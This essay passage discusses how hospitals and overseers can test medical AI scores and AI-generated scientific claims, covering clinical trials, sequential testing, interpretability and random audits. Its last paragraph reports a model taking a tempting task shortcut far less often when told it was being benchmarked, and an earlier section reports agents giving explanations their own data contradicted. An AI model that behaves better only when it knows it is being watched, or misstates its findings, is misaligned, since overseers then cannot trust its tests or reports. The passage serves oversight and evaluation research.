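The result is good evidence for the effect in those cells. Its strength as evidence about the model depends on how many other predictions the team tested and how often a randomly picked drug would succeed. If 1 drug in 50 had this effect, a team that tested ten at random would have an 18% chance of at least one success. Earlier research had connected the enzyme that silmitasertib blocks with the immune system, so the model could have reached the right drug through a familiar association. A record of 20 predictions,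 including the failures, would be far more informative than one success.

### Trials of acting on a pattern

The two best-known trials of gene-expression tests evaluated whether some women with breast cancer could safely skip chemotherapy. TAILORx used Oncotype DX, which turns the activity of 21 genes into a score from 0 to 100. Doctors already knew that women with higher scores relapsed more often, but they didn't know whether chemotherapy helped women with mid-range scores.

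The trial enrolled 10,273 women whose cancer was sensitive to hormones and had not reached the lymph nodes. Those with scores of 10 or less received hormone treatment alone, and those with scores of 26 or more also had chemotherapy. Researchers randomly assigned the 6,711 eligible women with scores of 11 to 25 to one of these two treatments. After nine years, 83.3% of the women assigned to hormone treatment alone were alive without a recurrence or a new cancer, compared with 84.3% of those also assigned to chemotherapy. The hazard ratio was 1.08 (interval 0.94 to 1.24), within the limit the researchers had set in advance. However, women aged 50 or under with scores of 16 to 25 seemed to get some benefit from chemotherapy.

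MINDACT enrolled 6,693 women and used MammaPrint, a 70-gene test. Its main question concerned the 1,550 women whose risk was high by ordinary clinical measures but low by the gene test. Researchers randomly chose which of the two would decide whether each woman got chemotherapy. Among those who went without it, 94.7% were alive after five years with no spread to distant organs (confidence interval 92.5% to 96.2%). The researchers had defined success as an interval entirely above 92%. The figure was about 1.5 percentage points higher among the women assigned to chemotherapy, and the gap was 2.6 points after eight years. Women would differ on whether a gain of that size justifies chemotherapy.

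These tests help women avoid needless chemotherapy, but the particular genes they measure may not matter, since many random sets of genes also predict survival by tracking cell division. Neither trial compared its test with a cheaper measure of cell division, so neither shows that measuring these genes is necessary.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains. In the trial, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each image a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. The radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers.

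*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly met its aim of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse.

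ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial doesn't establish that. Its interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. There were 82 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, with AI and 93 without. These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have turned up later, and some might never have caused harm. MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers,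 but it doesn't show whether women live longer as a result.

### A blood test that predicts cancer

Galleri, a blood test made by Grail, uses machine learning to find patterns of chemical marks on DNA fragments and predict whether a person has cancer and where it is. The NHS-Galleri trial enrolled about 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England and took blood from them three times over two years. Half had their blood tested with Galleri in addition to the usual screening.

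The pattern is real. *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that about a third of people with cancer tested positive, compared with fewer than 0.5% of people without it. *Grail multicancer early detection test* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that 52% of those who tested positive had cancer, and that in over 90% of these cases the cancer was in one of the first two places the test suggested.

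The researchers hoped that testing would reduce diagnoses of late-stage cancer (stages 3 and 4) by 20% across 12 types of cancer, but it didn't. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives a rate ratio of 1.03, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.14. The difference was not significant, and the interval also excludes any reduction larger than about 8%. The editorial published with the results gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for screening whole populations.

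Some of the other results were better. NHS-Galleri's *Did the test help find cancer early?* reports 14% fewer stage 4 cancers and 16% more stage 1 and 2 cancers in the tested group. The reduction in stage 4 cancers was 9% in the first round, 22% in the second and 26% in the third. The tested group also had more stage 3 cancers, especially after the first round, which may have picked up tumours that had been growing for years.

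Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, calls the stage 4 reduction clinically meaningful, since patients with stage 4 cancer usually do much worse. The researchers had specified this outcome beforehand. But Levin-Scherz notes that the overall 14% reduction was not statistically significant, and an encouraging number is easier to find among several secondary outcomes than in one main outcome. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Does screening with the Galleri test in the NHS reduce the likelihood* (2021), names late-stage diagnosis in its title, so nobody could replace that outcome with stage 4 diagnosis unnoticed.

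A test can predict cancer well and still do little for patients, because they benefit only if doctors find the cancer early enough for treatment to work better. Similarly, even if the heart-failure score identifies the right people ten years ahead, they gain nothing unless doctors can then give them care they would not otherwise have received.

### When the trial measures a substitute

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers can take sooner than the outcome people care about and use in its place. The stage of a cancer, for example, is a surrogate for death. Surrogates shorten trials by years, but a treatment can improve the surrogate without improving the outcome.

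A British trial of ovarian-cancer screening followed more than 200,000 women for a median of 16 years. Some had a yearly blood test for the protein CA125, and an algorithm tracked how each woman's level changed. This group had 47% more stage 1 cancers and 25% fewer stage 4 cancers than women who had no screening, so screening would have looked promising if the trial had measured only the stage of the cancers. But about 0.6% of the women in each group died of ovarian cancer.

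Stage and survival are only loosely related, even in theory. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* used English cancer records to model a trial like NHS-Galleri. It estimated that screening would reduce late-stage cancers by 6% to 23% over three years, but cancer deaths by only 6% to 9% over five. So even a large fall in late-stage cancers would be a poor measure of how many lives the test saved.

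A treatment can also improve a surrogate while worsening the outcome that the surrogate predicts. After a heart attack, people with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a later trial of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

An overseer can accept a surrogate more readily if, in earlier trials of similar treatments, changes in the surrogate went along with changes in the outcome. A correlation between the two among patients isn't enough, because irregular heartbeats and death were also correlated.

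### What waiting costs

Suppose 1% of people develop heart failure each year and the hospital wants to see 100 cases. It needs about 10,000 person-years of observation, which it can get by following many people briefly or fewer people for longer.

| Years of follow-up | People needed to expect 100 cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5,030 |
| 5 | 2,040 |
| 10 | 1,050 |

The numbers in the lower rows are slightly higher than simple division would give because people who have already developed heart failure can't become new cases. The hospital should recruit more people than the table shows, because an expected total of 100 cases gives it only about an even chance of reaching 100. A 95% chance requires roughly 18% more people, plus extra to allow for those who move away or die of something else.

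A one-year study tests only one-year prediction. The score might detect hearts that are already failing and be useless for forecasting the next nine years. Recruiting people at higher risk saves time, but the result then applies only to people like them. For an outcome that affects 1 person in 10,000 a year, observing 100 cases would take a million person-years, which only a national health system is likely to manage.

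To limit the cost of measuring the proteins, the hospital can freeze everyone's blood at the start, then test only the samples from the 100 eventual cases and a few hundred randomly chosen people who stayed healthy. All the samples should have spent about the same time in the freezer. The developers must deposit the finalized model on the first day.

A randomised trial has to be much larger. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether acting on the score prevents 20% of heart failure cases among everyone it screens. To detect this with a power of 0.8, it would need about 630 cases across the two groups, which would take roughly 70,000 person-years of follow-up. Detecting a 10% reduction would take more than 2,800 cases. The hospital should therefore do the silent test first, to avoid following tens of thousands of people to test a score that doesn't predict heart failure.

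### Stopping early without cheating

Stopping a 500-case test early saves time if the answer is obvious after 150 cases, but someone who keeps checking the p-value and stops when it falls below 0.05 will often stop on a lucky run. With five equally spaced checks, the false-positive rate is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%.

E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is false. The hospital can build one by making imaginary bets on the score. It pairs each new case of heart failure with a random participant who is still healthy, and the score is right if it ranks the case higher. A worthless score will be right half the time. The hospital starts with £1 and, for each new pair, bets half its money at even odds that the score will be right. A correct ranking multiplies the money by 1.5, and a wrong one halves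 it.

If the score is worthless, these bets are fair and the hospital should expect no gain. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone who makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. So the hospital can check its total after every pair and stop as soon as it has £20, and its false-positive rate will still be at most 5%. If the score gets 18 of the first 24 pairs right, the hospital has about £23 and can stop, whereas 12 right would leave it with about 3 pence.

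The hospital's registered standard was stricter, requiring an AUROC above 0.70. The hospital can test this by changing the odds so that the bet is fair when the score ranks 70% of pairs correctly. For example, each correct ranking could multiply the money by 0.75/0.70, or about 1.07, and each wrong one by 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. The hospital will then need about 490 pairs on average to reach £20 if the true AUROC is 0.75, or about 160 if it is 0.80.

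This flexibility can make the test much longer. If the true AUROC is 0.75, roughly one test in ten would need more than 1,000 pairs, while an ordinary test with a fixed sample would have ended long before. This simple version also wastes information because it compares each case with only one healthy person. And a test that stops on a good run tends to overstate the AUROC, which is another example of the winner's curse.

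E-values from separate groups of patients can be multiplied, even if the second hospital decided to run its test only after seeing the first result. E-values of 5 and 6 make 30, which passes the threshold that neither reached alone. P-values can't be combined this way when the decision to run the second test depended on the first result. NHS-Galleri's researchers plan to repeat their analysis with another 12 months of data. This is sensible, but they have already seen the first result, so an overseer should ask for a threshold that accounts for both analyses.

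None of this protects against artifacts. If the score is reading the laboratory, the imaginary money will grow just as fast.

### After the pattern goes into use

A successful trial shows that a model works with the patients, equipment and treatments of its time. A later change in any of these that makes the model less accurate is called drift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an automated warning for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed its patients and the system was raising false alarms. Ten-year predictions are especially vulnerable to drift. By the time the heart-failure score has passed its test in 2036, the laboratory may have replaced the machine that measures the proteins, and new drugs may have changed who develops the disease.

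The hospital therefore has to keep checking the score's calibration and AUROC. But once doctors act on a prediction, these checks become hard to interpret, because their actions can change the outcome.

Suppose a different score divides 200 critically ill patients into two groups of 100. Before doctors see the score, 40 patients die in the high-risk group and 20 in the low-risk group, which gives an AUROC of 0.62. Once doctors use it, they withhold intensive treatment from high-risk patients because they believe it would be futile, and 60 of those patients die. The AUROC rises to 0.71, so the score seems to have improved even though its use has caused 20 more deaths. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a model can harm patients in this way and still discriminate well after deployment.

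The reverse also happens. If doctors gave the high-risk patients a better treatment and only 20 died, the two groups would have the same death rate and the AUROC would fall to 0.50. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC might drop a score that had helped doctors save lives.

Treatment can distort a pattern even before anyone uses it. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on data from pneumonia patients and found that those with asthma were less likely to die. This was because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying. The pattern would have held for future patients at the same hospitals, and passed a silent test, as long as doctors didn't act on it. But if a hospital had used it to send people with asthma home, those patients would have lost the care that had kept their death rate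 low.

Randomisation can separate these effects. The hospital could randomly choose a tenth of patients and hide their scores from their doctors. It could then check whether the score still predicts accurately in that group, and compare the group's outcomes with other patients' to see whether using the score still helps. Hiding scores becomes much harder to justify once a trial has shown that using them helps patients.

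## Judging the explanation that comes with the pattern

Suppose the heart-failure score passes its tests. The hospital still has to decide whether the AI system's paragraph about stiffening heart muscle is a reason to trust the score more, or to use the score on kinds of patients that no test has covered. This explanation came from the AI system itself, but others come from researchers who inspect the system's internal workings.

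### Reliability or understanding

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should care more about whether a medical AI system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. London also argued that medical theories are often wrong, so demanding explanations could lead doctors to choose a less accurate system because its explanation is familiar. For example, some drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats had a sensible rationale, but more patients died on them than on a placebo.

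In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a general version of this position, called computational reliabilism. On their view, people are justified in believing the result of a computation they cannot follow if the process behind it usually gives true results. Evidence that it does can come from checking the program against known answers, varying its assumptions, the record of similar programs, and expert judgement. The hospital could collect all of this evidence without understanding the network.

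It is hard to say what the process is reliable at. A score can be reliable for British patients in their sixties but unreliable for patients in Lagos, and its record in one group doesn't show which other groups it is reliable for. The pneumonia data are probably the best example for people who think understanding is necessary. People could see the danger of acting on the low death rate among patients with asthma only because they knew intensive care had caused it.

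*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that do science. Eulig accepts that testing the output is enough when people will use a system under the conditions they tested. But a scientific claim usually covers conditions that nobody has tested, and someone with the wrong mechanism cannot predict where the claim will fail.

Both sides would let the hospital use a well-tested score on patients like those in the test, and both would want more tests before using it on anyone else. The hospital can't test every kind of patient, so a correct explanation would help it choose which tests to run. But people would need to be able to follow the explanation, which the legibility problem puts in doubt, and they would need some way to tell whether it is correct or merely fluent.

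### An Alzheimer's signal from inside a network

In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), Goodfire, a company that specialises in inspecting neural networks, describes how it examined Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood. Pleiades reads cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the bloodstream. Some letters in this DNA carry small chemical tags called methyl groups, and the pattern of tags differs between cell types.

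The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a network with 7 billion adjustable numbers, on 1.9 trillion tokens, each a DNA letter or a methyl tag. Outsiders cannot easily check the training data, which *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes as proprietary. To diagnose Alzheimer's, a second network combines what Pleiades computes about a person's many DNA fragments into a single prediction. Prima Mente trained this network on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. The two groups were well matched for age and sex.

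Pleiades turns each fragment into a long list of numbers that a human reader can't interpret. Goodfire first used probes, which are simple models used to predict a known property from such a list. The probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. A probe shows only what information the numbers contain, and the network that makes the diagnosis might not use that information.

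Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the diagnosis depends on. This is another network, which rewrites each list of numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, in the hope that each feature will match something a person can name. Goodfire then estimated how strongly each feature influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

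The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's. Fragment length does have a biological meaning. DNA in a cell is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between the spools, so a typical fragment is about 167 base pairs (DNA letters) long. Goodfire also found that 167 stood out on the curve that fragment lengths trace through Pleiades's internal numbers. But its write-up describes the curvature there as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so this finding is weak support.

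Goodfire then tested the idea without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. It resampled the 81 people at random 100 times and kept the 11 features that its procedure selected in at least 90 of the samples. A logistic regression using these 11 features had an AUROC of 0.78 (interval 0.56 to 0.95) on 25 people from OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing.

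If about half of the 25 had Alzheimer's, an AUROC this far from 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.02. That is decent evidence that the groups differ in some way, but the interval ranges from a nearly useless test to an excellent one. The 90% rule is also less strict than it sounds, because every resample came from the same 81 people. A feature that separated them by luck, or because of how their blood was handled, would keep being selected.

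Goodfire built models from two other kinds of feature in the same way. On the 25 people, the model using methylation had an AUROC of 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79), and the one using estimates of which cells the DNA came from had 0.54 (0.31 to 0.78). Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better. It may, but the gap between fragment length's 0.78 and methylation's 0.55 is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. A random choice among the three kinds of feature would also have picked the best one a third of the time, so the result is only mild evidence that inspecting Pleiades helped.

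A model that combined all three kinds of feature had an AUROC of 0.84 (0.66 to 0.97) on the OPTIMA group but only 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62) on people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But an artifact could produce the same result. If the model had learned differences in how Oxford researchers handled blood from Alzheimer's patients and healthy volunteers, it would also fail on a Parkinson's dataset from somewhere else.

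### How blood handling changes fragment length

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. This is a serious possibility because blood cells keep breaking down in the tube after a blood draw, and their DNA mixes with the DNA already there.

Berman, Erdman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels*, studied 89 patients with neuroendocrine cancer. About a third gave blood at a hospital near the laboratory, and their samples stood at room temperature for at most six hours. The others gave blood in other cities, and their samples stood for up to 24 hours on the way. Berman and colleagues sorted the samples into fifths by the share of DNA in long fragments (900 to 4,300 base pairs). In the top two fifths, long fragments made up 20% to 50% of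 the DNA, and all of these samples came from the other cities. The long fragments contained no detectable cancer DNA, which suggests that they leaked from blood cells in the tube.

A study of Alzheimer's could easily have the same problem. If healthy volunteers gave blood at a research centre and patients gave it at distant clinics, fragment length would differ between the two groups even if the disease had no effect on it. Many of Goodfire's 11 features measure the share of short fragments, which leaked long DNA would lower. If instead the healthy volunteers' blood had waited longer, patients could appear to have too many short fragments.

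Short fragments can also be a real but less specific signal. Berman and colleagues found that an excess of fragments shorter than 145 base pairs in cancer patients was not an artifact of handling and probably reflected inflammation or another general response of the body. If the same is true in Alzheimer's, the 11 features might pick out people who are unwell for many different reasons.

Other research is less worrying. *The effect of pre-analytical and physiological variables on cell-free DNA fragmentation* (van der Pol, Moldovan and colleagues, 2021) found that the type of collection tube and the processing time did not affect fragment sizes. This may be compatible with Berman and colleagues' result, because van der Pol and colleagues used tubes that stabilise the blood, and Berman and colleagues recommend such tubes when a laboratory can't process blood at once. But van der Pol and colleagues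 also found that handling can change how fragmentation varies across the genome. Goodfire's features measure fragment length region by region, so handling may affect them even if the overall sizes stay the same.

Goodfire tried to reduce such effects by ranking the regions within each person instead of using the raw measurements. This removes changes that affect every region equally, but not changes that affect some regions more than others. DNA from burst blood cells might cause uneven changes, since researchers chose regions that differ between cell types.

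Storage time also matters. Shao, Nguyen and Li (2025), in *Impact of Long-Term Plasma Storage on Cell-Free DNA Epigenetic Biomarker Studies*, examined 1,070 plasma samples stored for up to 14 years. Among cancer patients, longer storage was associated with more contamination by long DNA from cells. OPTIMA's last participant visits were in March 2015, so the 25 test samples had probably been frozen for about a decade or longer. Some of OPTIMA's healthy volunteers were recruited separately, in a group of 158 that began in 1997. If the healthy people in Goodfire's test came mainly from that group, their samples could be much older than the patients' samples.

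The 25 people are an independent cohort in the sense that other researchers recruited them. But both cohorts come from Oxford, so their blood samples could have been handled according to the same local practices.

Direct evidence on Alzheimer's is mixed. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found median fragment sizes of 167 and 165 base pairs, with no significant difference (p = 0.451). A single median per person could hide differences between regions, so this doesn't contradict Goodfire's result. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, describes earlier work that did find notable differences in fragmentation. That is encouraging for the pattern but makes it less new than Goodfire's title suggests.

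On this evidence, fragment length is a promising hypothesis but not yet a biomarker. Goodfire presents its work in much the same way, as a tool for deciding which hypotheses to test first. Inspecting the network also narrowed the range of artifacts to check for, which may be more important. Someone who knows that Pleiades relies on fragment length to detect Alzheimer's can look up what else changes fragment length and test for those causes, instead of having to worry about every possible artifact.

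### What would settle the Alzheimer's case

The cheapest useful experiment would be to take several tubes of blood from each of 20 healthy volunteers, process one tube after an hour, another after six hours and another after 24, and calculate the 11-feature score for each. If the delay changes the score by about as much as Alzheimer's seems to, the original result is hard to trust without a record of how long each sample sat before processing.

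The other need is for more people. Using the formula for the standard error of an AUROC, an estimate of 0.78 would need about 160 patients and 160 people without the disease to narrow its interval to 0.05 either side. That is roughly 13 times as many people as the 25 in Goodfire's test. A decisive study would also need:

- the same tubes, waiting times and storage times for both groups, with the times on record
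- a registered model that uses the 11 features
- diagnoses confirmed by brain scans or spinal fluid, because doctors can mistake other dementias for Alzheimer's
- people with other dementias and with inflammatory diseases, recruited and tested in the same way
- a comparison with p-tau217, a protein that is already a leading blood marker for Alzheimer's

The comparison with p-tau217 would show whether doctors gain anything from measuring fragments. The trade magazine GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% "success rate" at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, which rose to 97% when Prima Mente added protein markers such as p-tau217. The success rate of the protein markers alone would be more useful.

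GEN also reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in SANDBOX, a clinical study of people with suspected neurodegenerative disease at 15 sites in the UK. If the clinics take everyone's blood before they know the diagnosis, and handle it all the same way, waiting times should not differ much between people who turn out to have Alzheimer's and people who don't.

### Right answers with the wrong physics

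An AI system's own explanation needs at least as much checking. Eulig gave AI agents a physics problem with a known good solution. In a computer simulation, a light detector sits in ice while a muon or an electron passes 10 to 25 metres away. The agents had to find out whether the light's arrival times could distinguish the two particles.

A muon travels in a straight line, and some of its light reaches the detector in a sharp early burst. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One good way to tell the two apart is therefore the share of photons (particles of light) that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. In one set of runs at 10 metres, this share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

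Eulig ran 28 episodes, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. In seven of them, the agent reached a result that held up where it had been demonstrated, but explained it with physics that the agent's own data contradicted. In another seven, the agent gave no explanation for the measure it chose. The data therefore contradicted the explanation in a third of the 21 episodes that had one.

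Three Claude agents independently made the same mistake. They measured the share of photons arriving in the first 20% to 25% of the time between an event's first and last photons, rather than in a fixed nanosecond. At 10 metres, 92% of the photons from electrons arrived in this window, against 69% from muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper early burst, when in fact muons do. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so they usually included a few very late ones. These stretched the time span, so most of the other photons fell in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles leave only about four photons, the difference disappeared. The agents noticed that their measure got worse with distance and limited their claims, but they kept the wrong explanation.

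Eulig caught these three cases by redoing the calculations. With a one-nanosecond window on the same data, muons came out ahead of electrons, so the agents' explanation was false. This check works only when someone already knows a sound measure, so it is better suited to testing AI systems on familiar problems than to checking new discoveries.

The other four cases failed what Eulig calls a regime-shift check. In this check, a reviewer works out what the agent's explanation predicts under conditions that the agent did not use to support it, then compares the prediction with data. One Gemini agent argued that electron showers spread out the light, so arrival times should vary more for electrons than for muons at every distance. At 10 metres, the spread was indeed larger for electrons, at 5.7 nanoseconds compared with 4.7 for muons. But at 20 metres it was 9.1 for electrons and 10.3 for muons,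 and muons also had the larger spread at 25 metres. The agent already had these numbers when it wrote its report.

It is hard to know how well the checks would work elsewhere. Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes, so catching seven out of seven is weak evidence of the detection rate on new cases. One person did all the classifying, every episode used the same simulation, and no combination of model and prompt had more than five episodes. The episodes show that agents make this kind of mistake, but not how often. A wrong explanation can also pass the regime-shift check if its predictions happen to be correct in every case tested.

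Asking agents to criticise their own work gave mixed results. When a prompt required a section on what could be wrong with the conclusions, none of the five Claude agents combined a result that looked right with the wrong physics, but both Gemini agents did. Another prompt contained a false statement about the physics. All five Claude agents rejected it because of their data, but one then defended its choice of measure with claims that the same data contradicted. An overseer who had only seen that agent reject the false statement would have trusted it too much.

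### Whether explanations improve forecasts

If an explanation contains real insight, reading it should make people better at predicting what happens next. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Credit*, using AI models in place of people. An agent explained what a planned change to a machine-learning model would do and why. An AI forecaster then predicted the size of the effect. It made some forecasts from a plain description of the experiment, some with the matching explanation added, and some with an explanation the agent had written for another case.

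One benchmark used Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests of chemicals for potentially toxic effects. In each of its 72 cases, the forecaster had to predict how much a change would raise or lower a model's AUROC. Ning and colleagues asked for every forecast twice to see how much the answers varied, and later repeated the experiment with a second forecaster.

| Forecaster | Explanation supplied | Average gap between repeated forecasts | Average error |
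|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 0.0100 | 0.0206 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Matching | 0.0036 | 0.0204 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Another case's | 0.0041 | 0.0202 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 0.0070 | 0.0182 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Matching | 0.0028 | 0.0202 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Another case's | 0.0029 | 0.0201 |

With the first forecaster, matching explanations reduced the gap between repeated forecasts by 64.5%, but explanations from another case reduced it by 59.1%. The error hardly changed. With the second forecaster, the forecasts also became more consistent, but the average error was about 11% higher with the matching explanation than with none. The forecasts probably became more consistent because the explanations included numerical predictions, and forecasts that start from the same number tend to agree whether or not that number is right.

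The comparison with another case's explanation is a weaker test than it seems. On Tox21, the two cases had the same laboratory test, amount of training data and planned change, and differed only in their random seeds. In 27 of 36 such pairs, the real effects went in the same direction. A good explanation could therefore fit both cases. The comparison with no explanation avoids this problem, and it also showed no confirmed gain in accuracy.

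Ning and colleagues tried two other settings. In one, the mismatched explanation was about a different change, and matching explanations did give smaller errors than mismatched ones on one of the two outcomes, but their advantage over no explanation remained uncertain. In the other setting, the forecaster received 78 of the 144 explanations as empty forms because of how the software extracted them, so that result is hard to interpret. When they later supplied the full text of all 144, they still found no detectable gain.

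The forecaster predicted more accurately when it was given a true explanation. Ning and colleagues wrote notes for 40 artificial problems, stating whether the underlying relationship was a straight line or a curve. The average error was 6.4 percentage points without a note, 3.8 with a true note and 8.2 with a false one. So the weak results elsewhere may have occurred because the agents' explanations contained little true information that the forecaster didn't already have, and probably not because it ignored them.

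The increase in consistency should make an overseer cautious. If the hospital shows five cardiologists the paragraph about stiffening muscle and asks what they expect from the score, they may give similar answers because they have all read the same paragraph. The hospital should not count that agreement as evidence for the explanation.

### Giving an explanation the weight it has earned

A usable rule is to give an explanation more weight when its new predictions turn out to be correct. The hospital should register these predictions in advance, as it did when it tested the score, and choose ones that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. Plausibility alone is almost no evidence that an explanation is right, as the research on candidate genes for depression showed.

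To apply the rule, the hospital needs rival explanations. The heart-failure score might work because the proteins reflect stiffening heart muscle, declining kidneys, or ageing in general. Suppose the hospital considers these 40%, 40% and 20% likely. It could first test whether the score still predicts heart failure among people with healthy kidneys. It might then use ultrasound to check whether, among people of the same age and kidney function, those with high scores have stiffer hearts than those with low scores.

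| | Stiffening muscle | Declining kidneys | General ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any test | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that the score works in people with healthy kidneys | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Probability if it does | 62% | 7% | 31% |
| Chance that high scorers have stiffer hearts than matched low scorers | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Probability if they do | 87% | 2% | 11% |

The chances in the table are guesses, and a cardiologist could dispute any of them, but they show why the choice of prediction matters. If the score works in people with healthy kidneys, that is strong evidence against the kidney explanation, but it doesn't help decide between stiffening muscle and ageing, because both predict it. The system's explanation and its rivals all predict that the score will work in the next group of British patients, so success there would support the score but not the explanation.

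The hospital can also run its own version of the forecasting experiment by asking cardiologists to predict how well the score will do in 20 groups of patients on which it hasn't been tested. A third would see the system's explanation, a third an equally fluent one about kidneys, and a third no explanation. If the system's explanation does not lead to better forecasts, the hospital can ignore it and still use the score wherever the score has passed its tests.

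If the explanation improves the forecasts, the hospital has a reason to rely on it when deciding where to test next. For example, the stiffening-muscle explanation might imply that the score will work in Lagos but fail in patients whose hearts were damaged by an infection. The hospital would still need to test the score in both groups before doctors used it on those patients.

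## Overseeing more claims than can be tested

The heart-failure score is a single claim, and the hospital needs years to test it properly. AI systems can produce claims much faster. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system wrote 100 research papers in a 228-hour run, and that another writes papers for about $15 each. Mitchener and colleagues assume that a scientist needs two hours for each data analysis of the kind KOSMOS runs. At that rate, one person would need about two months to check an average run by repeating all 166 of its analyses.

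Suppose an AI system searches the hospital's records and submits 10,000 claims, each linking a measurement to a disease, and the hospital can test only 80 of them. The hospital can still estimate what share of the claims are false and find the ones for which a test would matter most.

### What a random audit can establish

The hospital tests 60 randomly chosen claims to estimate how much of the list is false. Suppose all 60 pass. If 5% of the list were false, this would happen only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). So the hospital can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the claims are false. That still allows 500 false claims, and the audit doesn't identify them.

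| Claims tested | Failures | Upper limit on the share that is false (95% confidence) | False claims this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 60 | 0 | 5% | 500 |
| 60 | 1 | 8% | 800 |
| 60 | 3 | 12% | 1,200 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 100 |

The length of the list hardly affects the percentage. Sixty clean tests would also give a limit of 5% for a million claims, but up to 50,000 of them could then be false.

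These limits assume that every test gives the right answer, but a typical replication can give the wrong one. Even if all 60 claims were true, about 12 would fail by chance in tests with a power of 0.8. Suppose 42 of the 60 pass, and a false claim has a 2.5% chance of passing. The estimated share of true claims is then (0.70 − 0.025) / (0.80 − 0.025), or about 87%, with an interval from roughly 72% to 100%. To get near the limits in the table, the hospital needs enough patients in each test to make the result almost decisive.

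The hospital also has to define what counts as a pass before the audit starts. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success. A claim too vague to test should count as a failure, or an AI system could pass the audit by making vague claims.

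### Why the sample must be random and late

Developers choosing the 60 claims can pick the safest ones, and cardiologists may pick claims that look familiar, which are more likely to be true than the rest. Random selection avoids both problems. It also keeps the limit valid when many claims come from the same data and fail together, because the limit's validity depends only on how the hospital drew the sample.

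The hospital should draw the sample after the developers have submitted the final list, with a hash to prove that nobody has changed it. Otherwise the system could put more effort into the claims it predicted would be tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

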